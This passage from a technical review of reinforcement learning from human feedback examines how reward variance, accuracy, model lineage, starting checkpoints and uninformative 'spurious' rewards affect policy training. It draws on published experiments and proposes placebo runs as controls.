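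The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This left the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged, so its accuracy was 100%. All the reward models were then put on one scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 5,000 scores, from ten answers to each of 500 prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
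|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% of prompts using the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did, but with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but inaccurate on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Policies trained with more accurate reward models generally reached a given gold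 reward at a lower KL divergence, as in the three-answer example.

This experiment doesn't cleanly separate variance from accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers have a correlation of 0.999, so either could explain which model trained the policy best. The only exception is the shrunken ArmoRM, which is unusual because RLOO compares answers to the same prompt, so shrinking the reward gaps on half of the prompts almost removes those prompts from training. This confirms that a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reward models have this problem.

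Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data and a different gold reward. The table gives correlations with the rise in gold reward after one epoch, calculated across the six reward models. That epoch covered half of the training prompts.

| Set-up | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
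| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The combined measure averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers. It predicted the gain well in three of the four set-ups, while variance alone did in only one. In the third set-up, the five trained reward models had almost equal variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance could explain little of the difference in their gains. With only six reward models, even the correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.98.

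Variance correlated more strongly with the rise in the proxy reward, at 0.98 in the first set-up. Part of that correlation is automatic, because if two policies change in exactly the same way, the one with the more spread-out scores shows the larger rise.

### Four public reward models

A second set of experiments used four reward models released by other developers. Their RewardBench scores were 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 88.4 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B, 74.5 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B. The experiments used each reward model to train several policies with RLOO for one pass over the prompts, with three runs for each combination of reward model and policy. The rises are in standard deviations of the normalised scores.

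| Policy | Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, after SFT | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, after SFT | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 | 71.6% | 0.487 | 0.280 |
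| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.562 | 73.7% | 0.484 | 0.278 |
| | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.600 | 73.7% | 0.743 | 0.320 |
| | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.644 | 67.6% | 0.898 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.261 | 73.1% | 0.194 | 0.105 |
| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.323 | 75.8% | 0.232 | 0.124 |
| | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.299 | 75.1% | 0.213 | 0.097 |
| | RM-Gemma-2B | 0.336 | 64.7% | 0.339 | 0.101 |

The best reward model differed between these policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best on the fine-tuned Llama policy and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was clearly best on the Instruct version, while GRM-Gemma-2-2B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B tied for best on Pythia. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average on each of three larger policies (about 3 billion parameters), although its lead on the Instruct policy was within the noise.

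RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the lowest accuracy on every policy's answers, and training with it always produced the largest rise in proxy reward. On the fine-tuned Llama policy, each point of proxy reward brought only 0.31 points of gold reward, compared with 0.57 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B. The two reward models still produced nearly the same gain in gold reward, because RM-Gemma-2B raised proxy reward much more. On Pythia, the larger rise in proxy reward didn't make up for RM-Gemma-2B's lower accuracy.

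### What survives rescaling, a new β or GRPO

A uniformly narrow reward spread is easy to fix. In the three-answer example, the compressed reward model's disadvantage comes entirely from the scale of its rewards, so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 removes it. Without a KL penalty, reducing the spread to a tenth makes training with infinitely small steps ten times slower but doesn't change the path the policy takes, so a higher learning rate would compensate.

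The Pythia experiments removed differences in overall scale by normalising each reward model's 5,000 scores to a variance of 1. ArmoRM's reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that about a quarter of its variation was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which RLOO ignores. For the best-separating proxy, 63% of the variation was between answers to the same prompt, which gave it a stronger training signal at the same overall scale.

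This suggests that the gold reward may have improved the policy more slowly at first partly because of how the normalisation treats differences between prompts. Multiplying its scores by about 1.6 would give them the same within-prompt spread as that proxy's. Razin and colleagues report that preliminary tests of reward scaling didn't change their findings, and neither did varying the learning rate or the KL coefficient. They give no figures for these tests, but the result is evidence against an explanation based on scale alone.

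Multiplying all scores by the same number cannot fix a spread in scores that is uneven across prompts. If a reward model separates answers well on coding prompts but barely at all on requests for advice, multiplying every score by ten leaves advice with the same small share of the update. GRPO can fix this by dividing each prompt's centred scores by their standard deviation, at the risk of amplifying noise. This should restore most of the signal that the shrunken ArmoRM lost, provided the spread is still large compared with any constant added to the denominator.

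The available GRPO runs don't show conclusively how much this matters. They covered the four public reward models and three of the smaller policies, but not the shrunken ArmoRM. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance and the largest gold gain, 0.131, compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. On the fine-tuned Llama policy, all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, and the differences were within the noise. If the GRPO runs used two answers per prompt, as in the described settings, standardisation would have made every nonzero advantage the same size, so the policy would have learned only from which answer scored higher.

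Some methods without a value model keep the spread in rewards. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant described in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so wider gaps between rewards still produce larger advantages.

Standardisation also can't create a signal that the sampled answers don't contain. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to an excellent answer that the policy samples with probability 0.001, and 0 to everything else. The reward variance is about 0.001, and a group of eight answers contains the excellent one less than 1% of the time. In all other groups the scores are equal, so every method that compares them produces zero advantages. More samples or a better initial policy would help, but changing β wouldn't.

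### When errors help

Even with a suitable scale, reward variance doesn't capture everything that makes a reward model effective for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines which answers gain probability during training and shows that some scoring errors can speed up learning by keeping the policy from settling on mediocre answers.

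Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with probability 0.30 and bad ones the rest of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. If each answer has its own logit, that logit grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The rate is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer therefore becomes much more common, and the excellent one can become even rarer. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes and the policy barely improves.

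Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 too. Only the excellent answer then has an above-average reward, so only its logit grows. This error lowers the reward variance from 0.70 to 0.04, yet it can help the policy approach the best possible reward sooner. Training on the true rewards would still improve the policy faster at first, because a mediocre answer is much better than a bad one. Which reward model is better therefore depends on how long training lasts and how good the final policy has to be.

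Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough. They assume exact gradients, no KL penalty and answers with no features in common. If excellent and mediocre answers are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the delay may disappear.

They also found signs of stalling in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

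To apply the theory to reward models, Shang and colleagues defined harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average score on that prompt. Training is unlikely to make those answers more common. They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, training with RLOO and using ArmoRM as the gold reward. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

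### Raising the variance on purpose

If low reward variance slows training, a developer could try to increase the variance. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores in each group to maximize their variance without changing their average or reversing their order. The adjusted scores take at most three values: the top of the allowed range, the bottom, and one value in between.

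For example, if four equally likely answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the allowed range is 0 to 6, the adjusted scores are 0, 0, 6 and 6. The adjustment raises the variance from 3.5 to 9 but erases the difference between the two best answers.

Yang, Gu and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with GRPO on original and adjusted scores from two public reward models, with four runs of each. The adjusted scores produced a higher gold reward after the same number of steps. This is good evidence that changing the gaps between scores can speed up training, but weaker evidence that higher variance was the cause, because GRPO's standardisation removes the increase in overall spread and leaves only the change in relative gaps. In the example, the advantages change from −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60 to −1, −1, 1 and 1.

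Another option is to leave the scores alone and favour prompts on which they already vary, as *MMR1* (2025) does for reasoning about images and text. *MMR1* bases this choice on a proof that, under its assumptions, the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The improvement is in the reward used for training, so the guarantee applies to true quality only if that reward is accurate.

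With verifiable rewards, accuracy is less of a concern and the variance is easy to calculate. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, a policy that succeeds with probability p has a reward variance of p(1 − p). *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) uses this to justify aiming for a success rate of one half, where the variance is highest, at 0.25. At a success rate of 1%, it is only about 0.01. With a learned reward model, scores on a prompt may vary widely for reasons unrelated to quality, such as length, so selecting prompts by variance alone could give the reward model's mistakes more influence over the policy.

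## How much does the result depend on the initial checkpoints?

Razin and colleagues proved that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. In practice, a reward model's accuracy may matter less than how closely its starting checkpoint is related to the policy's. The main evidence comes from RewardBench 2, in which Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The three reward models that scored highest on the benchmark produced some of the worst policies.

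### Seventeen reward models and one policy

The policy was Tülu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on demonstrations. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. A version trained with DPO on the Tülu 3 preference mixture, the dataset also used for most of the reward models, averages 60.3, which is a useful target. Every PPO run used prompts from the same mixture, with β at 0.05. Malik and colleagues tried various hyperparameters and reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model.

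Twelve of the reward models started from Tülu 3 8B SFT or its later RL version and were trained at least partly on the Tülu mixture. Three of these were trained with flipped preference labels to make them deliberately bad. Two more started from Tülu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on the Skywork mixture, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs from existing datasets. The last three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant. Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model and use the same tokenizer, so they differ only in post-training.

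Each reward model was also tested with best-of-16 sampling from the untrained policy. The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different tasks, so they aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Learning rate, epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B RL | Both | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 2 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Both | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
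| Tülu 8B RL | Both | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
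| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tülu | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
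| Tülu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 2 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The nine good reward models in the first rows all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about level with the DPO version. The three from Llama Instruct ranked highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but their policies scored only 54.5 to 56.4. They also took the top three places on the original RewardBench, on the checkable prompts of PPE and on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead a reward model. A developer who chose the top model on any of these benchmarks would therefore have ended up with a worse policy.

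A second table in the paper gives different RewardBench 2 scores for some of the same reward models. The scores differ by at most 0.6 points, and the PPO and best-of-16 results are identical, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions.

### One experiment, several correlations

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on which of these reward models it includes.

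| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the one that scored 6.1 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All except the three with flipped labels | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The nine good ones from the Tülu lineage, with Tülu data | 9 | 0.72 | −0.25 |

The positive correlation with PPO depends mostly on a single reward model, whose benchmark score and policy were both so bad that its point largely determines the slope of the line. Without the three flipped reward models, the correlation is negative, mainly because the Llama Instruct group has high benchmark scores and poor policies, while the Tülu group has lower benchmark scores and good policies.

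Among the nine good reward models from the Tülu lineage, the PPO results differ by only 1.2 points, which is little more than noise. The correlation of −0.25 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.5, so it doesn't show that accuracy was harmful.

As in the earlier experiments, the benchmark is better at identifying a broken reward model than at ranking good ones. Here it could also mislead a developer choosing among downloaded reward models of different lineages. The correlations don't estimate how well accuracy predicts policy improvement in general, because Malik and colleagues picked the reward models to cover a wide range.

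Best-of-N is much less sensitive to the choice of sample. Its correlation with the benchmark is positive in every row and was 0.87 in a larger test with 113 reward models.

### The size of the lineage gap

Some of the reward models differ only in their starting checkpoint, which allows a cleaner comparison than the group averages. With Tülu data, one epoch and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the two reward models from Tülu SFT produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, on average 3.5 points higher than the policy from the Llama Instruct reward model (56.4). With both datasets and otherwise the same settings, the reward model from Tülu SFT produced a policy that scored 60.4, about 5.3 points higher than the average for the two from Llama Instruct (54.5 and 55.8).

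Two pairs of reward models have identical listed settings. The PPO results within these pairs differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The lineage gap is several times larger and appears with both datasets, so it is probably not due to chance.

The evidence about Skywork data is weaker. With one epoch and the same learning rate, the reward model trained only on Skywork data led to a score of 58.5, compared with an average of 59.9 with Tülu data. That 1.4-point gap is about the size of the noise. The two-epoch version did worse, at 57.0.

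Reporting the best checkpoint may also understate the harm. If a policy improves briefly and then deteriorates, its best checkpoint comes from before the decline, so the 54.5 could come from a policy that barely changed or from one that later became much worse.

### Possible causes

Malik and colleagues found one possible cause. They had each reward model rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own starting model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models trained on the same data.

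Studies of language models as judges have found mixed evidence of this kind of bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three did neither. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after adjusting for quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B disfavoured its own. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no preference for answers from their own families. By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an experiment with four open model families in which judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

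Even if reward models generally gave higher scores to answers from their own model family, that would not explain the PPO results. Suppose a reward model from the Tülu lineage adds half a point to every answer that sounds like Tülu. During training, all the answers come from the Tülu policy, so they all get the same bonus, which mostly disappears when the algorithm computes advantages. The bias affects training only if it raises the scores of some of the policy's answers more than others.

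The reward model's initial checkpoint could affect the result by determining which text the reward model finds familiar. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reviews work which found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If reward models do the same, one that starts from the policy's own SFT model would favour answers to which that model already assigns high probability. This would act like an extra KL penalty and keep the policy close to its starting point. A reward model that starts from Llama Instruct would instead pull the policy towards phrasing typical of Llama. This is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why moving towards Llama Instruct, a capable assistant, should lower benchmark scores.

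Another possibility is that reward models misjudge answers from an unfamiliar model. The best-of-16 results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because the reward models from Llama Instruct were the best at picking from the Tülu policy's initial answers. They might still misjudge the answers the policy writes later in training. One could test this by saving answers throughout the PPO run and measuring each reward model's accuracy on them.

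Differences in score scale between the reward models could also contribute, because all the runs initially used the same β. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs that had gone badly, with β lowered to 0.0325, and found the same gap. Lowering β this much is like multiplying the scores by about 1.5, which would have helped if the scores were slightly too compressed but not if they were too spread out. Putting all the reward models on a common scale would be a better test.

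The reward models trained on Skywork data may have produced weaker results because they hadn't trained on the prompts that PPO used. This can't explain the Llama Instruct results, since all three of those reward models had trained on the Tülu mixture. The value model may have changed lineage too, if it started as a copy of the reward model.

### What a single policy can't show

All three reward models from outside the Tülu lineage started from the same checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Perhaps reward models from that checkpoint train every policy poorly, whatever the policy's lineage. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers complicates the software. This excluded reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models, even though the best of these reward models had scored 73.3 on the benchmark.

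Separating lineage from general quality takes at least two policies and two reward models, with every combination trained. Let A and B be two model families. The same-family advantage is

h = ½ · [ (lead of A's reward model over B's on policy A) − (lead of A's reward model over B's on policy B) ].

h is zero if A's reward model is better by the same amount on both policies, since the lead then reflects general quality, and positive if each reward model is better on its own family's policy. Malik and colleagues measured only one of the two leads. Measuring the other would require training Llama Instruct as the policy with each kind of reward model.

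### Training across model families

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to this design in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They used PPO to train four policies with each of seven reward models and tested the results on 20 benchmarks. Two of the reward models are their own POLAR models, which first learn to detect whether two answers came from the same language model. During PPO, the POLAR models score each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The table gives the change in the average benchmark score.

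| Reward model | Family | InternLM3-8B policy | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy | Qwen2.5-32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | InternLM | +1.33 | +0.70 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | InternLM | +1.60 | +0.34 | +1.20 | +0.76 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Llama | +1.43 | +1.86 | +2.09 | +1.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | Gemma | +1.85 | +2.08 | +2.89 | +2.15 |
| WorldPM-72B | Qwen | +4.00 | +2.28 | +3.88 | +2.66 |
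| POLAR-1.8B | InternLM | +6.11 | +5.35 | +5.40 | +4.06 |
| POLAR-7B | InternLM | +6.69 | +8.97 | +5.95 | +5.98 |

Training a policy with a reward model from another family usually worked. Of the 28 trained policies, 26 improved, and POLAR-7B's largest gain was on a policy from another family. The reward models also ranked in a similar order for all four initial policies, so in this experiment a reward model's general quality mattered more than whether it came from the same family as the policy.

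Using a reward model from the same family as the policy may still give a small advantage. Skywork-Reward-8B beat InternLM2-Reward-7B by 1.16 points on the Llama policy but by only 0.10 on the InternLM policy, so the formula gives an estimated advantage of (1.16 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.53 points. The table allows eight such comparisons if we leave out POLAR, which has access to reference answers. Their estimates range from −0.25 to 0.85 and average about 0.4. The experiment has no repeated runs, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain, but none of the estimates is close to the gap of 3.5 to 5 points in the Tülu experiment.

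Two models in the same family here don't necessarily descend from the same checkpoint. InternLM2 and InternLM3, for example, are different generations. The closest match in the table is Skywork-Reward-8B with the Llama policy, since both start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But the larger reward model from the Gemma family did slightly better with the Llama policy.

Some serious losses don't show up in the averages. InternLM2-Reward-7B raised the Llama policy's score on general tasks from 15.59 to 25.37 but lowered its coding score from 70.69 to 59.24. The same reward model raised the InternLM policy's coding score by about four points. This difference may not be due to model family, because Skywork-Reward-8B also lowered the coding score most on the Llama policy, its closest relative.

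*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) also used one reward model, a Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, to train policies from two families successfully. One policy resembles Tülu 3 8B SFT because it is the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on demonstrations from another source, Google's Gemini. GRPO raised this policy's average on three chat benchmarks from 7.1 to 32.1. A Qwen policy prepared the same way rose from 12.0 to 31.0.

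These benchmarks use a language model as judge, while most tasks in the Tülu experiment have checkable answers, so the two results don't directly conflict. A reward model from another lineage might improve a policy's writing without improving its mathematics or knowledge. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the Llama policy in the GRPO experiment improved by only 1.5 points.

Results from the earlier experiments are also mixed. Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe used a Qwen-based reward model to improve a GLM policy, but in the experiments of Lai and colleagues, the only reward model from outside the policy's lineage was also the only one that ruined its policy. It therefore makes sense to test a reward model from a different lineage before relying on it, rather than reject it because of its lineage.

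Malik and colleagues recommend training a reward model from one's own checkpoint with the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model, even though the result may score lower on a benchmark. With both datasets, their best reward model from Tülu 8B SFT scored 68.2, compared with 72.8 from Llama 8B Instruct and 64.9 from the pretrained Llama. The checkpoint's skills also carried over to the reward model. Qwen is good at mathematics, and reward models trained from Qwen Instruct were especially good at judging it.

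Starting the reward model from a larger checkpoint can also help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best result on Arena-Hard with style control, while smaller ones made the policy worse at mathematics and coding. A developer may therefore have to choose between a small reward model from the policy's lineage and a much larger one from another.

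### Where the policy starts

The policy's starting checkpoint determines how much room there is for improvement. When Malik and colleagues prepared their best-of-16 test, they also tried using stronger models to generate the answers. These models got so many answers right that it hardly mattered which answer a reward model picked. Similarly, if a policy already solves nearly all the test problems before PPO, good and bad reward models may appear equally useful.

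A weak initial checkpoint has more room to improve, but the resulting policy may still not be good, even after a large gain. Bhaskar and colleagues trained six initial checkpoints with GRPO and the same reward model. The table shows their average scores on the three chat benchmarks. The averages can be negative because one benchmark's scale runs from −100 to 100. In these runs, the policy answered without first writing out its reasoning.

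| Starting checkpoint | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | −28.4 | 9.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | −19.8 | 23.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | 7.1 | 32.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT | 12.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after further SFT | 18.5 | 35.8 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after further SFT | 17.1 | 31.8 | 14.7 |

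The pretrained models improved the most but still finished lowest. Much of their gain probably came from learning to answer like an assistant, which SFT teaches more efficiently. A reward model tested only on a pretrained policy could score well by teaching this basic behavior, even if it can't improve a policy that already has it.

The measured gain also depends on which checkpoint it is counted from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.1 as released, but the extra SFT lowered this to 17.1 before GRPO raised it to 31.8. That is a gain of 14.7 points over the SFT checkpoint but only 8.7 over the released model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the extra SFT raised the score, so the gain over the released model (25.7 points) was larger than the gain from GRPO alone (17.3).

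Other experiments also find no starting point that is best for every model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward came from a model that learned to distinguish the policy's answers from demonstrations. A policy trained from an SFT version of Gemma 3-4B won 61.8% of comparisons against the original Instruct model, but training from the Instruct model itself brought almost no improvement. With different data, a Qwen policy improved from both starting points.

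Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams, using automatic quality metrics as the reward. SFT beforehand was essential for Llama 3.1 8B but largely redundant for Qwen 2.5 14B. Qwen's diagrams matched the descriptions less well after training than without it.

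The starting checkpoint can even determine whether a reward keeps working. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes training on mathematics problems without the correct solutions. The policy answered each problem several times and earned a reward for matching its own most common answer. Pretrained Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while Tülu 3 8B SFT improved at first and collapsed later. Unlike a fixed reward model, this reward depends on the policy's own answers, so a weaker starting policy also makes the reward less accurate.

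### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A policy can also improve for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues showed this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), using mathematics problems with checkable answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

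| An answer earned a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the initial policy's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| It put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers almost never improved Llama or OLMo models (OLMo is an open family from the Allen Institute for AI), and sometimes made them worse.

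Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training, even with uninformative rewards, at least 90% of answers included code. If each group's accuracy had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%. That is only about eight of the 21 points, so something else must have changed too.

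In a later abstract for ICML 2026, *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, which can amplify behaviour that the model already favours. Without clipping, the updates that raise and lower each token's probability would cancel out on average, because the reward is unrelated to the answer.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated the batch. If updates raise the probability above 0.12, clipping removes the updates that would raise it further but keeps those that lower it, so on average it falls back. If the probability drops below 0.08, clipping tends to bring it back up in the same way. For a token that started at 0.90, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can never push it down, though it can push it back up from below 0.72. Over many updates, this favours choices the policy was already likely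 to make. For Qwen2.5-Math, those choices tend to include a style of reasoning that works.

Other papers dispute this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the cause is data contamination, with Qwen having already seen the test problems during pretraining and reinforcement learning only helping it recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes memorisation and looks for the network layers responsible. However, it treats any question that the model gets right only after training as leaked, so it partly assumes its conclusion.

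*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over different answers) and provides little to learn from. It also reports that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This makes contamination of the training problems less likely, but the test problems could still be contaminated.

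One result from Shao and colleagues fits the contamination argument. The AIME 2025 problems are newer than the models' training data, and on them the rewards other than correctness changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while the correctness reward did clearly better. But the new problems are also harder, so memorisation isn't the only possible reason for the smaller gains.

### Adding a placebo run

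An improvement over the initial checkpoint doesn't prove that the policy learned anything from the reward model. A placebo run would help to test this. The developer trains the same policy with the same prompts and settings but randomly shuffles the reward model's scores among the answers to each prompt. For example, if four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, they get those same four scores in a random order. Unlike replacing the scores with coin tosses, shuffling preserves their average and spread for each prompt and removes only the connection between score and answer.

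Subtracting the placebo result from the ordinary result estimates what the information in the scores contributed. In the Qwen experiment, with the coin toss as the placebo, correct rewards contributed 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between two rewards, but it can change how important that difference looks. Gains of 27.1 and 24.1 points become 5.7 and 2.7 after the subtraction, so the first reward contributed about twice as much as the second.

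A comparison needs a separate placebo for each policy and training recipe. Reward models can share a placebo unless their score distributions differ greatly. The placebo also needs repeated seeds, because noise in its result affects every estimate that uses it.

In the Tülu experiment, one of the reward models with flipped labels scored 21.9 on RewardBench 2, near the 25 expected from guessing, and its policy ended at 54.2, almost exactly where it began. This run was, by accident, close to a placebo, and it suggests that the six-point gains from the good reward models came from what those models had learned. The source of the gains is less clear in the comparison by Li and colleagues, which used a Qwen model as the policy. All four of their reward models raised its creative writing score, by 3.6 to 6.2 points, but without a placebo run it is impossible to know how much of that gain an uninformative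 reward would also have produced.

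## How much does the result depend on the training method and its implementation?

A placebo run measures what the scores contributed under one training recipe. A different recipe can change which reward model produces the most improvement, because training methods use the scores differently and software libraries vary in how they implement each method.

### Does a ranking carry over to another method?

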